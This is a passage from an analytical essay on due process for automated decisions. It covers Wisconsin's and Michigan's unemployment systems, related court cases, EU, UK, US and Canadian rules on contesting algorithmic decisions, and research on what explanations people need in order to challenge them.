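Software that makes mistakes may still make fewer than the people it replaces. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 officials made nearly half of all food assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. When researchers placed 2,000 test calls to government offices in 2021, fewer than 40 percent of those to unemployment agencies reached a live person. An agency that rejects a flawed tool may be keeping a worse process, so the tool's risk of error under the *Mathews* test should be judged against that of the process it would replace.

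Wisconsin's experience shows how hard that comparison can be. In November 2020, the state's workforce department had 98,915 "holds" on the unemployment claims of 65,348 people. A hold stops a claim until staff resolve a doubt about eligibility. The department hired Google and a subcontractor to build a predictive model from about 2.9 million holds that staff had already resolved. For each open hold, the model predicted whether the department could remove it, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The department considered only predictions that scored above 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the type, and left the other holds for staff. It did not deny anyone benefits based on the model's predictions.

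The department's own projections put the system's error rate between 5.5 and 26.8 percent, depending on the week, from December 2020 to June 2021, although a state official later said that "it made no mistakes." In about a week that December, the department removed 45,913 holds at a projected error rate of around 23 percent, which implies more than 10,000 wrong removals. The department accepted less risk as the backlog shrank, and by the autumn of 2021 the projected rate was between 2.2 and 4.1 percent.

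Ho and colleagues compare the 5.5 to 26.8 percent with a federal quality measure for ordinary processing, which stood at 29 to 33 percent. They caution that the comparison is unclear, and there are several reasons to agree. The lower figures do not necessarily mean that the model did better than the staff.

For the federal figure, reviewers score the elements of each decision against minimum criteria, as the U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook 301* (2012) explains. A decision that reaches the right result can fail because its explanation is inadequate, so the figure is not a count of wrong outcomes. Under the department's *Core Measures*, states draw a random sample of 30 or 50 decisions each quarter, and a decision needs 95 points to pass. The department's *Performance Measures* treat a pass rate of 75 percent as acceptable.

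Wisconsin's figure came from comparing the model's predictions with what staff had done. If staff get 10 of every 100 holds wrong, a model that copied them perfectly would have a projected error rate of zero but a true error rate of 10 percent. A model that got every hold right would appear to be wrong 10 percent of the time. The department also used the model where its confidence was highest, which probably left staff with the harder cases.

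The department also did not check a sample of the holds it had removed. It told the auditors that no relevant law had changed, so the model should be as accurate as it was in the November 2020 tests, and that sampling would delay people's claims. The auditors replied that testing a model before use is different from monitoring it. Their argument was stronger because the department, though it may have been right about the model's accuracy, had no recent evidence for it.

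The most important difference is who bears the mistake. A wrongly removed hold might lead the state to pay someone who was not eligible, and Wisconsin law barred the state from collecting such overpayments because they were its own error. Due process protects people from losing what they are entitled to, so for that purpose a 23 percent error rate of this kind matters less than a 5 percent rate of wrongful denials.

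The department had no error rate for its staff's manual work. Instead, it told the auditors that judges had reversed the decision in 35 percent of claimants' appeals in 2019. That figure covers only people who appealed, so it can't serve as the error rate for everyone else.

### What American courts have held

In cases about automated decisions, courts have so far mostly asked what the affected people could find out and how they could respond. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the Idaho case about the Medicaid "Budget Tool," the judge also examined the formula. He found that the state had built it on poor data and that it produced arbitrary results for many people. A clearer letter explaining a person's budget would not have made the budget less arbitrary.

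*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned scores that the district could use to dismiss teachers. A private company calculated the scores from students' test results with a secret formula, and neither the teachers nor the district could check its work. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and he allowed their procedural due process claim to go to trial. He did not order the company to reveal its formula, reasoning that if the secrecy was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy instead. The two sides settled before a trial, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

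### Michigan's fraud accusations

The largest American dispute concerns the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Private vendors built it for $47 million. When the system flagged a discrepancy, the state sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the federal appeals court that later heard the case, the system treated a failure to answer within ten days as fraud. Ho and colleagues write that the state accused about 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015 and seized millions of dollars from their wages and tax refunds, in most cases without human review beforehand. Martin and colleagues add that some people reported fines of up to $100,000.

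A later review found that 93 percent of the fraud accusations it examined were wrong. The error rate across all of Michigan's unemployment claims would have been much lower, because the system accused only some claimants.

A system that looks for something rare can classify most cases correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and software catches 900 of them but also flags 5 percent of the honest claims, or 4,950. It has classified about 95 percent of all claims correctly, yet about 85 percent of the claims it flagged are honest. California had a lower error rate during the pandemic, but more than half of the claims it stopped were still legitimate. It stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had flagged, and about 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate.

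Michigan's problems went beyond the difficulty of detecting rare events. Ho and colleagues cite warnings in status reports that MiDAS could not read large parts of the older data, and a 2016 finding by the state auditor that the agency had not fully analyzed and validated its data. Whatever the cause, when an accusation has a 93 percent chance of being wrong, a human should review the file before the state takes someone's wages.

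Two sets of lawsuits followed. In the federal case, *Cahoo*, state officials argued that the software, not they, had caused any violation of due process. The appeals court rejected this argument in 2019 because the officials had implemented and overseen the system. But the trial court later refused to let the claimants sue as a class, since they had lost money in different ways and at different stages. That left only four people in the case, although the fault may have affected tens of thousands.

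In 2023, the appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors based on qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The four claimants had received notices and could have appealed, and months or years passed before the state took anything from them. The court held that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was inadequate, but it did not rule that MiDAS was lawful. The contractors, whom the claimants had also sued, settled for $180,000.

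The state case, *Bauserman*, went better for the claimants. The agency decided that the lead plaintiff, who had received unemployment benefits, had committed fraud, and it intercepted his tax refund and garnished his wages. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held that people who alleged that the agency had violated their due process rights under the state constitution could sue the state for money. Ho and colleagues describe the outcome more broadly, as a finding that the agency's untested automated decisions violated the state constitution. Later in 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to more than 8,000 people, an average of no more than about $2,500 each.

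Ho and colleagues complain that the litigation, especially the federal case, came down to the wording of notices. Nobody had to establish how the agency could have designed a better system or supervised its contractors, which is partly why Ho and colleagues argue that due process should require agencies to evaluate such systems. Their criticism of the federal case is fair, but notices deserved attention because a person who never learns of an accusation can't correct it, however good the software is.

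### An understaffed office and a Spanish subsidy

A shortage of interviewers, not software, caused the trouble in *Holmes v. Knodell* (2024). Missouri required people who applied for food assistance to complete an interview. Applicants said they waited on the phone for hours without reaching anyone, and the agency then denied their applications because they had not been interviewed. One office they could visit instead had a line out the door and a wait of more than two hours.

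This was also a shared error, even though humans ran the process. The federal court ordered monitoring of the agency's progress in answering calls and offering interviews. That remedy addressed the cause for every applicant, which the federal case in Michigan never did. An agency therefore can't satisfy due process just by keeping software out of the decision. Courts can presumably supervise a formula as well, since this one could supervise a call center.

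Duke Law (2026) reports a growing number of lawsuits over decisions officials made with the help of AI. It quotes law professor Brandon Garrett, who argues that the government owes people meaningful notice and that "a black box system offers no notice." He favors models that show which factors they used and how much weight each one had.

On September 11, 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled on BOSCO, software that determines who qualifies for a subsidy known as the "social bonus." Ferrari Zumbini recounts in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that the court recognized the right of Civio, a nonprofit, to see the source code. Civio had not applied for the subsidy, but it could examine the program once on behalf of all applicants, few of whom would have had the money or skill to do so themselves.

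## What do present laws require, and do they grade procedure by stakes?

Pell's lawyers, like those in Idaho and Houston, would have to rely on a constitutional clause written long before computers existed. Several governments have now written rules specifically for automated decisions. The rules differ in which decisions they cover and what the affected person receives, and few give more procedure to people with more to lose.

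Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, classify systems for contesting decisions along two axes. The first runs from rules, which fix the steps in advance, to standards, which require something like "suitable" safeguards and leave the details to whoever applies them. The second runs from laws that guarantee only a procedure to laws that also give the person substantive rights, such as a definition of what counts as a mistake.

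The US Fair Credit Billing Act combines fixed steps with substantive rights. It lists what counts as a billing error and gives cardholders 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until the dispute is resolved, the company may not try to collect the disputed amount. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law on online copyright, also sets fixed steps. If a platform removes a video after a copyright complaint and the uploader formally objects, the platform must restore it within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues, without having to decide who is right.

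Europe's "right to be forgotten" is a substantive standard. People can ask a search engine to stop listing certain results about them, and the company must weigh their privacy against the public's interest in the information. Article 22 of the GDPR is a purely procedural standard, which lets people contest a decision but doesn't set out the steps or define a wrong decision.

A standard can require more procedure when the stakes are higher. But the company or agency whose decision is being contested is usually the first to interpret the standard, and it has little reason to interpret it generously.

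### Laws that require full automation

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that the right does not apply if the person consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorizes it. An organization that relies on consent or a contract must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to state a view, and a way to contest the decision.

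These three safeguards are a minimum only for decisions that rest on consent or a contract. If a statute authorizes the decision, that statute must contain suitable safeguards, which the binding text of Article 22 does not list. Benefits agencies usually act under statutes, so someone in Pell's position in Europe would have to check her national law. According to Ferrari Zumbini, Germany has since 2017 allowed fully automated administrative decisions only where officials have no discretion. This limit does not depend on how much the person could lose, so software could decide a very serious case that required no discretion, while a trivial case that did require it would need a human.

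The word "solely" caused more trouble, because a lender could have an employee sign each refusal and argue that Article 22 did not apply. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had produced her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

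The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

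This ruling covers the loan officer who could not approve anyone with a score of 580. It may also cover Pell's official, if the official nearly always adopts the software's figure. The court gave no percentage, so it is unclear whether an official who departs from the output in one case out of five still "draws strongly" on it. The ruling is also awkward in practice, because the applicant can contest the score with SCHUFA but only the bank can give her the loan.

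Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council agreed on its position on October 21. It will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. According to the consultancy usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an agreement is expected in the first half of 2027. Until then, the original article remains in force.

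The United Kingdom has already rewritten its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act lets organizations automate significant decisions in many more situations, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention, and contest it. These safeguards do not depend on consent or a contract, so people dealing with public agencies can use them too.

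The British law applies only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement," wording that makes it harder to avoid the law by having someone merely sign off on the result. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has long advised that a reviewer must actually consider the case and have the authority to change the result. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. These limits protect people in Pell's position, but only because her assessment contains medical information. A family that lost its rent money because of a mistake about income would get only the ordinary safeguards, though it might be worse off than she is.

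### Laws that look at the software's influence

Other laws apply even when a human makes the final decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organization makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits.

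Article 86 gives no right to contest a decision, so a person who learns from the explanation that the decision was wrong has to find another law under which to challenge it. The AI Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. If Pell's 29 hours came from a fixed formula, she might have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even though a formula the state keeps secret can be as hard to inspect as a learned model.

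Article 86's start date is unclear. The AI Act has generally applied since August 2, 2026, and the amended Article 113, which sets the timetable, does not list Article 86 among the parts that start later. But the rules for classifying systems like those in Pell's case as high-risk do not apply until December 2, 2027. A bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk before then. A rejected applicant could answer that the Act already contains the list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

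Another amendment in the same package, published in the EU's official legal database, EUR-Lex, in July 2026, favors the bank. If a high-risk system is in use before the new rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design afterwards. Public authorities and their suppliers have until August 2, 2030, to bring their systems into compliance. On its face, this exemption covers the whole Act, including Article 86. So someone who loses a benefit in December 2026 may have a formal right to an explanation, but should expect a dispute about whether it applies yet.

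In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which gave US federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and train its operators. They must also give people affected by its decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet these conditions must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver.

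The memorandum combines testing with individual appeals, but the appeals provision is weak. The phrase "where appropriate" gives agencies a lot of discretion. The 2024 memorandum it replaced also required agencies to notify people when AI had contributed to an unfavorable decision, but the 2025 list of practices omits this duty. People who do not know that software was involved are unlikely to ask for human review. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, so it would not help Pell, whose hours a state agency sets.

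In May 2026, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced a broader 2024 law that never took effect. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), it requires disclosure that such a tool is in use, an explanation after an adverse outcome, a right to correct data, and meaningful human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

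Colorado's legislators removed most of the duties that applied to whole systems. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that businesses no longer have to conduct impact assessments, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that they no longer have an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining rules depend heavily on individuals noticing that something went wrong.

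"Materially influence" is a better trigger than "solely" for the loan officer's case, but it creates its own disputes. According to the National Law Review, the phrase means the tool plays a meaningful role in the decision. A business that wants to avoid the law can claim that its employees treated the score as one consideration among many. To prove otherwise, the consumer would need records of how often employees departed from the score, and the business holds those records.

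### A law that ignores the software

These arguments don't arise under a federal rule on prior authorization, because it applies to every denial, whether a person or software made it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services issued the rule in January 2024, and its main deadlines took effect in January 2026. It covers private Medicare plans, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, but not most employer plans or requests for drugs.

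An insurer must give the doctor a specific reason for each denial. Most covered insurers must also answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven calendar days. Each year they must publish how many requests they approved and denied, and how many they approved only after an appeal.

In Kaminski and Urban's terms, this rule guarantees only a procedure. It does not define medical necessity or change who hears an appeal. It does grade procedure by stakes in one respect, because a patient whose health could suffer from a week's delay gets an answer in three days. Insurers can't avoid the deadline by having a person sign the decision, and patients don't have to prove that software was involved.

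The rule would not help a patient whose problem lies in the software, because "specific reason" does not include the scoring rules or the data behind the denial. A law that ignores how the insurer reached its decision can guarantee that the patient gets a reason quickly, but it gives the patient no way to check whether that reason actually decided the case.

### Canada's ladder

Canada comes closest to grading procedure by stakes. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, requires federal departments to assess each system's impact and assign it to one of four levels. The duties increase with the level. The table shows the main duties as of 2019. The government has since amended the directive but kept the four levels.

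| Level | Likely effects | Notice | Explanation | Human role | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | General explanation of common results, such as a web page of questions and answers | Software may decide alone | None |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Plain-language notice on the program's website | On request, after a denial | Software may decide alone | At least one expert |
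| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | Published description of how the system works | With every denial | A human makes the final decision | At least one expert |
| IV | Very high; permanent | Same as Level III | With every denial | A human makes the final decision | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |

A department finds the level by filling out a long questionnaire about the program, the decision and the data. The answers produce an impact score as a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25 percent puts the system in Level I, up to 50 percent in Level II, up to 75 percent in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV. The department also earns points for measures that reduce risk, such as consulting outside experts or checking the quality of the data. If it earns at least 80 percent of those points, it can reduce its impact score by 15 percent.

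A system with an impact score of 55 percent is in Level III, so a human has to make the final decision. If the department has done enough to reduce the risk, the score falls to about 47 percent, which puts the system in Level II, where software may decide alone.

The Mathews test partly supports this reduction, because a human decision maker may prevent fewer errors if the department has already made them less likely. But careful testing does not change what a person loses when the system gets a case wrong. The directive combines the severity of the harm and the quality of the precautions into one number, so a good score on precautions can hide a severe harm. The department also answers the questionnaire about its own system, although it has to publish the results.

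Each system gets a single level, whatever the stakes for a particular person, much as Powell considered typical cases rather than exceptional ones. A system that mostly handles small, temporary payments may be in Level II even though a few recipients would lose their homes without the money. The department could fix this by sending those cases to an official, but the levels do not require it to.

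Under the directive, notice, explanations and human involvement increase with the level, but options for challenging a decision do not. Departments must tell people about whatever options already exist, but the directive creates no new appeal, even at Level IV. A person who wants more than the existing options would have to go to court, where Canadian judges consider, among other factors, how important the decision is to the person when deciding how much procedure fairness requires.

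Most of the other laws have a single threshold. Once a decision is "significant" or "consequential," everyone gets the same safeguards, whether the software has refused them a small loan or ended their home care. A single threshold is easier to administer, since a company only has to determine whether each system's decisions are covered. But if a legislature requires extensive procedure for every covered decision, businesses will complain that the law covers too many, and if it covers many decisions, it will be tempted to require little procedure.

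Article 22 still leaves some room to grade procedure by stakes. It calls for "suitable" safeguards and lists three as a minimum, so a court could require more for a decision about home care than for one about a loan. But until a court does so, neither a person contesting a decision nor an agency designing an appeals process can count on it.

### The case for an individual right

Kaminski and Urban observed in 2021 that American proposals for regulating AI relied mainly on measures applied to whole systems before harm happens. They argued that people should also have an individual right to contest AI decisions. They would model this right on due process, adapt it to digital decisions, and extend it to private companies, to which the Constitution's Due Process Clauses usually do not apply.

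Testers might approve a formula that is right for 95 percent of recipients without learning that the nurse ticked a wrong box in Pell's questionnaire. An individual right to contest gives the agency a reason to listen to Pell even when its system performs well on average.

The case for extending the right to decisions made by companies is also strong, since people often cannot take their business elsewhere. But a company would then judge challenges to its own decisions, quickly and in large numbers, and a bare standard would let it decide what "contest" means. A rule with fixed steps is therefore safer for companies, at least for common disputes such as wrong data or mistaken identity, where the same few steps fit nearly every case.

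The most serious objection is that individual rights leave the work of contesting a decision to people who have just lost something. They have to notice the mistake, understand it and find the time to object, and many won't. Ferrari Zumbini gives an extreme example from China, where a 2021 law lets people reject decisions made solely by automated processes. She found no case in which a citizen had obtained information in court about an algorithm that a public authority used.

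This objection is decisive against relying on an individual right alone, but Kaminski and Urban wanted that right in addition to testing and oversight. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, kept individual rights but removed most of the duties that would have made businesses look for their own mistakes.

### After the person objects

A right to contest a decision does little for people if the organization doesn't have to answer them. The GDPR sets a general deadline: an organization must tell a person within one month what it has done about a request, and it can take two more months if the request is complicated. The British articles on automated decisions set no deadlines of their own. Britain's previous law gave people a month to ask for a new decision when a statute had authorized the automated one, and normally gave the organization a month to respond. The American memorandum requires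 "timely" human review but doesn't define "timely", and the Canadian directive sets no time limit for deciding a challenge.

The laws are also vague about the reviewer's power. Article 22 gives people a right to human intervention by the organization that made the decision, so the reviewer may be a colleague of the person who made it. European regulators advised in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new from the person affected. Under that advice, a reviewer could correct the nurse's mistake in Pell's questionnaire. It is less clear that a reviewer could give Pell 42 hours if the answers were right and the formula was wrong.

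Protection while a dispute is pending is even rarer. Under the GDPR, a person who disputes the accuracy of data can have the organization restrict its use while it checks. But this does not require anyone to keep paying a benefit in the meantime, and an agency might respond by delaying the claim altogether. The Fair Credit Billing Act gives more protection to someone disputing a restaurant bill, since the card company cannot collect the money until it has investigated.

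Most of these laws also don't establish what a successful challenger should get. The GDPR allows people to claim compensation for harm caused by a violation, but a decision can be wrong without violating the GDPR. An agency that agreed to reconsider Pell's case might restore her hours from the day of the original cut or only from the following month.

Older benefits law settles several of these questions without mentioning software. Federal Medicaid regulations normally require a state to send notice at least ten days before it reduces someone's care. If Pell asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, the state generally has to keep her at 42 hours until the hearing decision, ordinarily due within 90 days. If she wins after a cut has taken effect, the state must correct it retroactively. If she loses, the state may try to recover the cost of the extra hours from her. That risk could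 keep someone with a good case from asking for them.

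## What must a person be told in order to contest?

Federal Medicaid rules would get Pell a hearing, where the official in charge would have a figure of 29 hours from software that the state uses for thousands of people. If Pell says only that she needs more help, he may sympathize, but he has no reason to change the figure. She needs to give him a good reason, and whether she can find one depends largely on what the state tells her beforehand.

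Stewart tried to measure how much such information matters, using 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Among disputes that had ended, people with at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people with none won 1 of 11. Stewart does not claim that access caused the wins, and its true effect is probably much smaller than this gap. Stewart coded the cases alone and counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so a strong case could itself count as access. The collection also includes regulators' consent decrees and large settlements, which helps explain why plaintiffs won 85 percent of the time overall. Starting from what people have to prove is a better way to decide what they need to know.

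### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a state pays a cash benefit to anyone who earns less than $2,000 a month. Owen Pratt, a warehouse worker, applies in June. He worked 30 hours a week and earned $2,400 a month until the end of April. Then his employer cut him to 20 hours a week, so he now earns $1,600 a month. The state's latest wage report covers January to March. A learned model uses that report and a few other facts to estimate the probability that a claimant currently earns less than the limit. The state approves anyone whose estimate is above 50 percent. Pratt's estimate is 30 percent, so the state sends him a letter of refusal.

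The decision is wrong about Pratt, because he earns less than the $2,000 limit. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "normatively incorrect" because it fails the decision-maker's own aim, here to pay everyone under the limit. But it may be right given the data. If 30 of every 100 claimants with records like Pratt's earn less than the limit, the model's estimate is accurate and the state has followed its own rule. A decision is "epistemically incorrect" if it departs from what accurate data, properly weighed, would support.

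The correct decision about Pratt is *y*, which is 1 if he earns less than $2,000 and 0 if he doesn't. The correct decision given the data is to approve him if *p*(*x*) > τ, where *x* stands for his true characteristics, *p*(*x*) for the share of people with those characteristics who earn less than the limit, and τ for the cutoff of 50 percent. The state estimates *p* with a model and takes *x* from its own records, and either the estimate or the records may be wrong.

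Neither standard covers whether the limit should be $2,000 or the cutoff 50 percent. Freiesleben and colleagues want grounds that a decision-maker could not reject without giving up its own principles, since most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court. The drawback is that a model that accurately reflects a discriminatory labor market may be correct given the data, so people who object to discrimination need other arguments.

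### Why common explanations fall short

Computer scientists have developed several ways to explain a model's results without examining its inner workings. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the applicant's data that would have changed the decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) fits a linear formula to the model's results for invented people similar to the applicant, which shows whether each factor raises or lowers the score. Anchors finds conditions under which similar people almost always get the same decision as the applicant.

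Many scholars hoped that people could discover a model's mistakes by comparing these explanations with common sense. If asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, for example, something is probably wrong with the model. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this but prove that, even when the applicant's common sense is right, the conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere near her case, so its decision about her may still be correct.

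The proof uses a deliberately simple lender. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 equal to her true chance of repaying, and the lender should approve everyone who scores at least 0.5. Its faulty model instead approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 is refused, and a counterfactual explanation tells her that she would have gotten the loan at 0.26. She objects that such a small difference shouldn't matter. She is right, but the lender should also refuse an applicant at 0.26, so the model's mistake is approving that applicant.

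The other two methods can mislead in the same way. For an applicant at 0.60, LIME would show that a better chance of repaying lowers the score. That is absurd, but the model correctly approves her and everyone close to her. For an applicant at 0.55, Anchors would give the rule that the lender approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. She can see that the rule is wrong for someone at 0.49, but her own approval is correct.

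These examples prove that the inference can fail, though not how often. But for almost any case, most models make mistakes on some similar cases, so an official could accept everything the applicant found and still reasonably uphold the decision.

### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself: incorrect data, overlooked evidence, and equally good models that give conflicting results. Pratt's old wage report could lead to any of the three.

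Suppose the state's file wrongly lists Pratt's current monthly pay as $2,400. Pratt sends his pay stubs, an official enters $1,600, and the model's estimate rises from 30 to 90 percent. The state should now approve him, because it can reject the new result only by doubting the model it relies on for everyone else. To make this argument, Pratt has to know which figure the state used and be able to find out how correcting it changes the estimate. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see their own data and to have "what-if" access, which lets them run the model on a limited number of altered inputs.

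But suppose the field is called "average monthly pay, January to March." Then $2,400 is correct, and if Pratt asks the state to fix its records, the state can truthfully reply that there is nothing to fix. He needs to add evidence that the model was not given, such as a letter from his employer about the cut in hours. Few people with his wage record earn less than the limit, but nearly everyone with that record and such a letter does. The same outdated report caused the refusal, but a right to have errors corrected would not help him here, so he also needs a right to add evidence.

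Freiesleben and colleagues support that right with a theorem showing that a decision-maker who uses additional evidence perfectly makes, on average, no more mistakes than one who ignores it. Real officials don't use evidence perfectly, and claimants choose what to send, so someone whose hours had gone up would not mention it. An official can reduce that problem by asking for all recent pay stubs instead of one document the claimant picked.

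The third kind of evidence comes from how developers build learned models. They make many choices that the data do not settle, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers with which training begins. Suppose the state's contractor trains 100 models that are equally accurate overall, and 65 of them refuse Pratt while 35 approve him. Whether the data support refusal or approval, at least 35 of the models are wrong about what the data show. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong, and the state had no better reason to use the one it picked than any of the others.

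This evidence is weaker than the other two kinds because it does not show which group of models is wrong. If 70 percent of people with Pratt's record really do earn more than the limit, the 35 approving models have misread the data and are right about him by luck. The theorem also assumes that the data are accurate. If all 100 models used the same false entry, they might all refuse Pratt, and their agreement would be no evidence that he is ineligible. Freiesleben and colleagues treat disagreement among models as a ground for reversal, but they don't say how much is enough. A split of 65 to 35 is a good reason for an official to check Pratt's pay stubs before refusing him, but a poor reason to pay him without checking.

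This third argument does not apply to software with fixed rules. If Pell's hours come from a formula the state wrote, there are no alternative models to compare.

### Getting a review and winning it

Huang and Grote ask for less from an explanation. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough information to trigger a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. They are still pessimistic about counterfactual explanations, mainly because any decision has many of them.

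Employers rejected Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, after he took personality tests. If he knew that a better test score would have gotten him an interview, he could use that to contest the rejection. But it may be equally true that more work experience would have gotten him one, and an employer that chooses the explanation can tell him only about the work experience. Checking every possibility takes many tests, because a model might reject someone for a combination of two traits when neither alone would have made a difference. Two traits produce three combinations to test, and ten produce 1,023.

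Two of Huang and Grote's other examples closely match the grounds in Pratt's case. Aisha is refused a mortgage because of her debt-to-income ratio, which may be wrong because of a clerical error. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if the bank happened to choose one about that ratio, so Huang and Grote think the bank should show her its record and ask whether it is right. A model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan, presumably because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron, so even if the model is 95 percent accurate overall, he has a medical reason to think its prediction about him is wrong.

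Both papers recommend showing people their data and letting them test the model with changes they choose themselves. Huang and Grote add a caseworker who helps choose the tests, since Behm might not have realized that his illness had anything to do with his score. The papers disagree most clearly about discrimination. Huang and Grote think an applicant may have enough grounds to demand that the employer revoke its decision if she can show that, with everything else the same, she would have gotten an interview had she been white. This explanation reveals a fault in the decision about her, because race should not have influenced it. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such arguments out.

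Freiesleben and colleagues also assume a decision-maker who wants to be right and will respond to good evidence, while Huang and Grote expect an adversarial one. Huang and Grote's lower standard is most useful when the decision-maker, such as a private employer, doesn't have to reconsider without a good reason. People who claim public benefits can usually get a first review by asking for one, so the harder problem for Pratt and Pell is what to say in that review.

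### What people ask for

Interviews with people who might face such decisions suggest that many care little about the model. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people in six countries who had rented out their homes for short stays. Each received a fictional letter from their city accusing them of illegal holiday rental and warning of a penalty of up to €21,750. The researchers based the scenario on software that Amsterdam had designed but had not deployed as of January 2024. An information sheet listed the factors behind the result, such as "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter +2.5."

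All the participants first wanted to know why the city had flagged them. They couldn't learn this from the list of factors, because a factor such as a street code doesn't prove that anyone rented out a home. One participant asked for the actual reasoning and added, "Don't give me these numbers." Participants who imagined they had broken the rules were willing to accept the warning if the city showed them evidence. Some began to question the software only when they imagined they had not rented out their homes, which is very hard to prove.

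Participants who knew little about AI mostly did not want to learn how the system worked, because they didn't see how they would use the information. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to know about the model, the weights and how developers had built it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts' views on explanations under the GDPR, takes the stricter position that people must understand both how a model works and why it reached the decision before they can contest it. That requirement is reasonable for a lawyer or technical expert who argues the case. But if an agency put all this information in the first letter, many people would stop reading before they reached the mistake in the decision.

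Some objections went beyond the participants' own cases. Whatever they knew about AI, participants wanted to question whether the city could lawfully use it for this purpose and whether the policy behind the decision was sound. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, found a similar interest when they asked 24 people, recruited through a job agency and a housing complex for retirees, to judge whether an institution should adopt a system. One predicted job seekers' chances of employment, and the other was a health-monitoring wristband for older people. Participants who thought a system was risky asked what its owners intended to do with it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked.

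An official who reviews one person's case usually can't abolish the system, but whether the system is legal can still affect that case. If no law allows the city to use the software, that may be a reason to cancel the warning. People therefore need to know what legal authority the agency relies on, which the agency can state in one sentence of a letter. People who think the system is legal but a bad idea need to know which council or department decided to use it.

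The interviews by Yurrita and colleagues are limited because all the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, none faced a real penalty, and a few said they would not normally have read the information sheet. Someone who has just lost a benefit may have less time and help than these participants.

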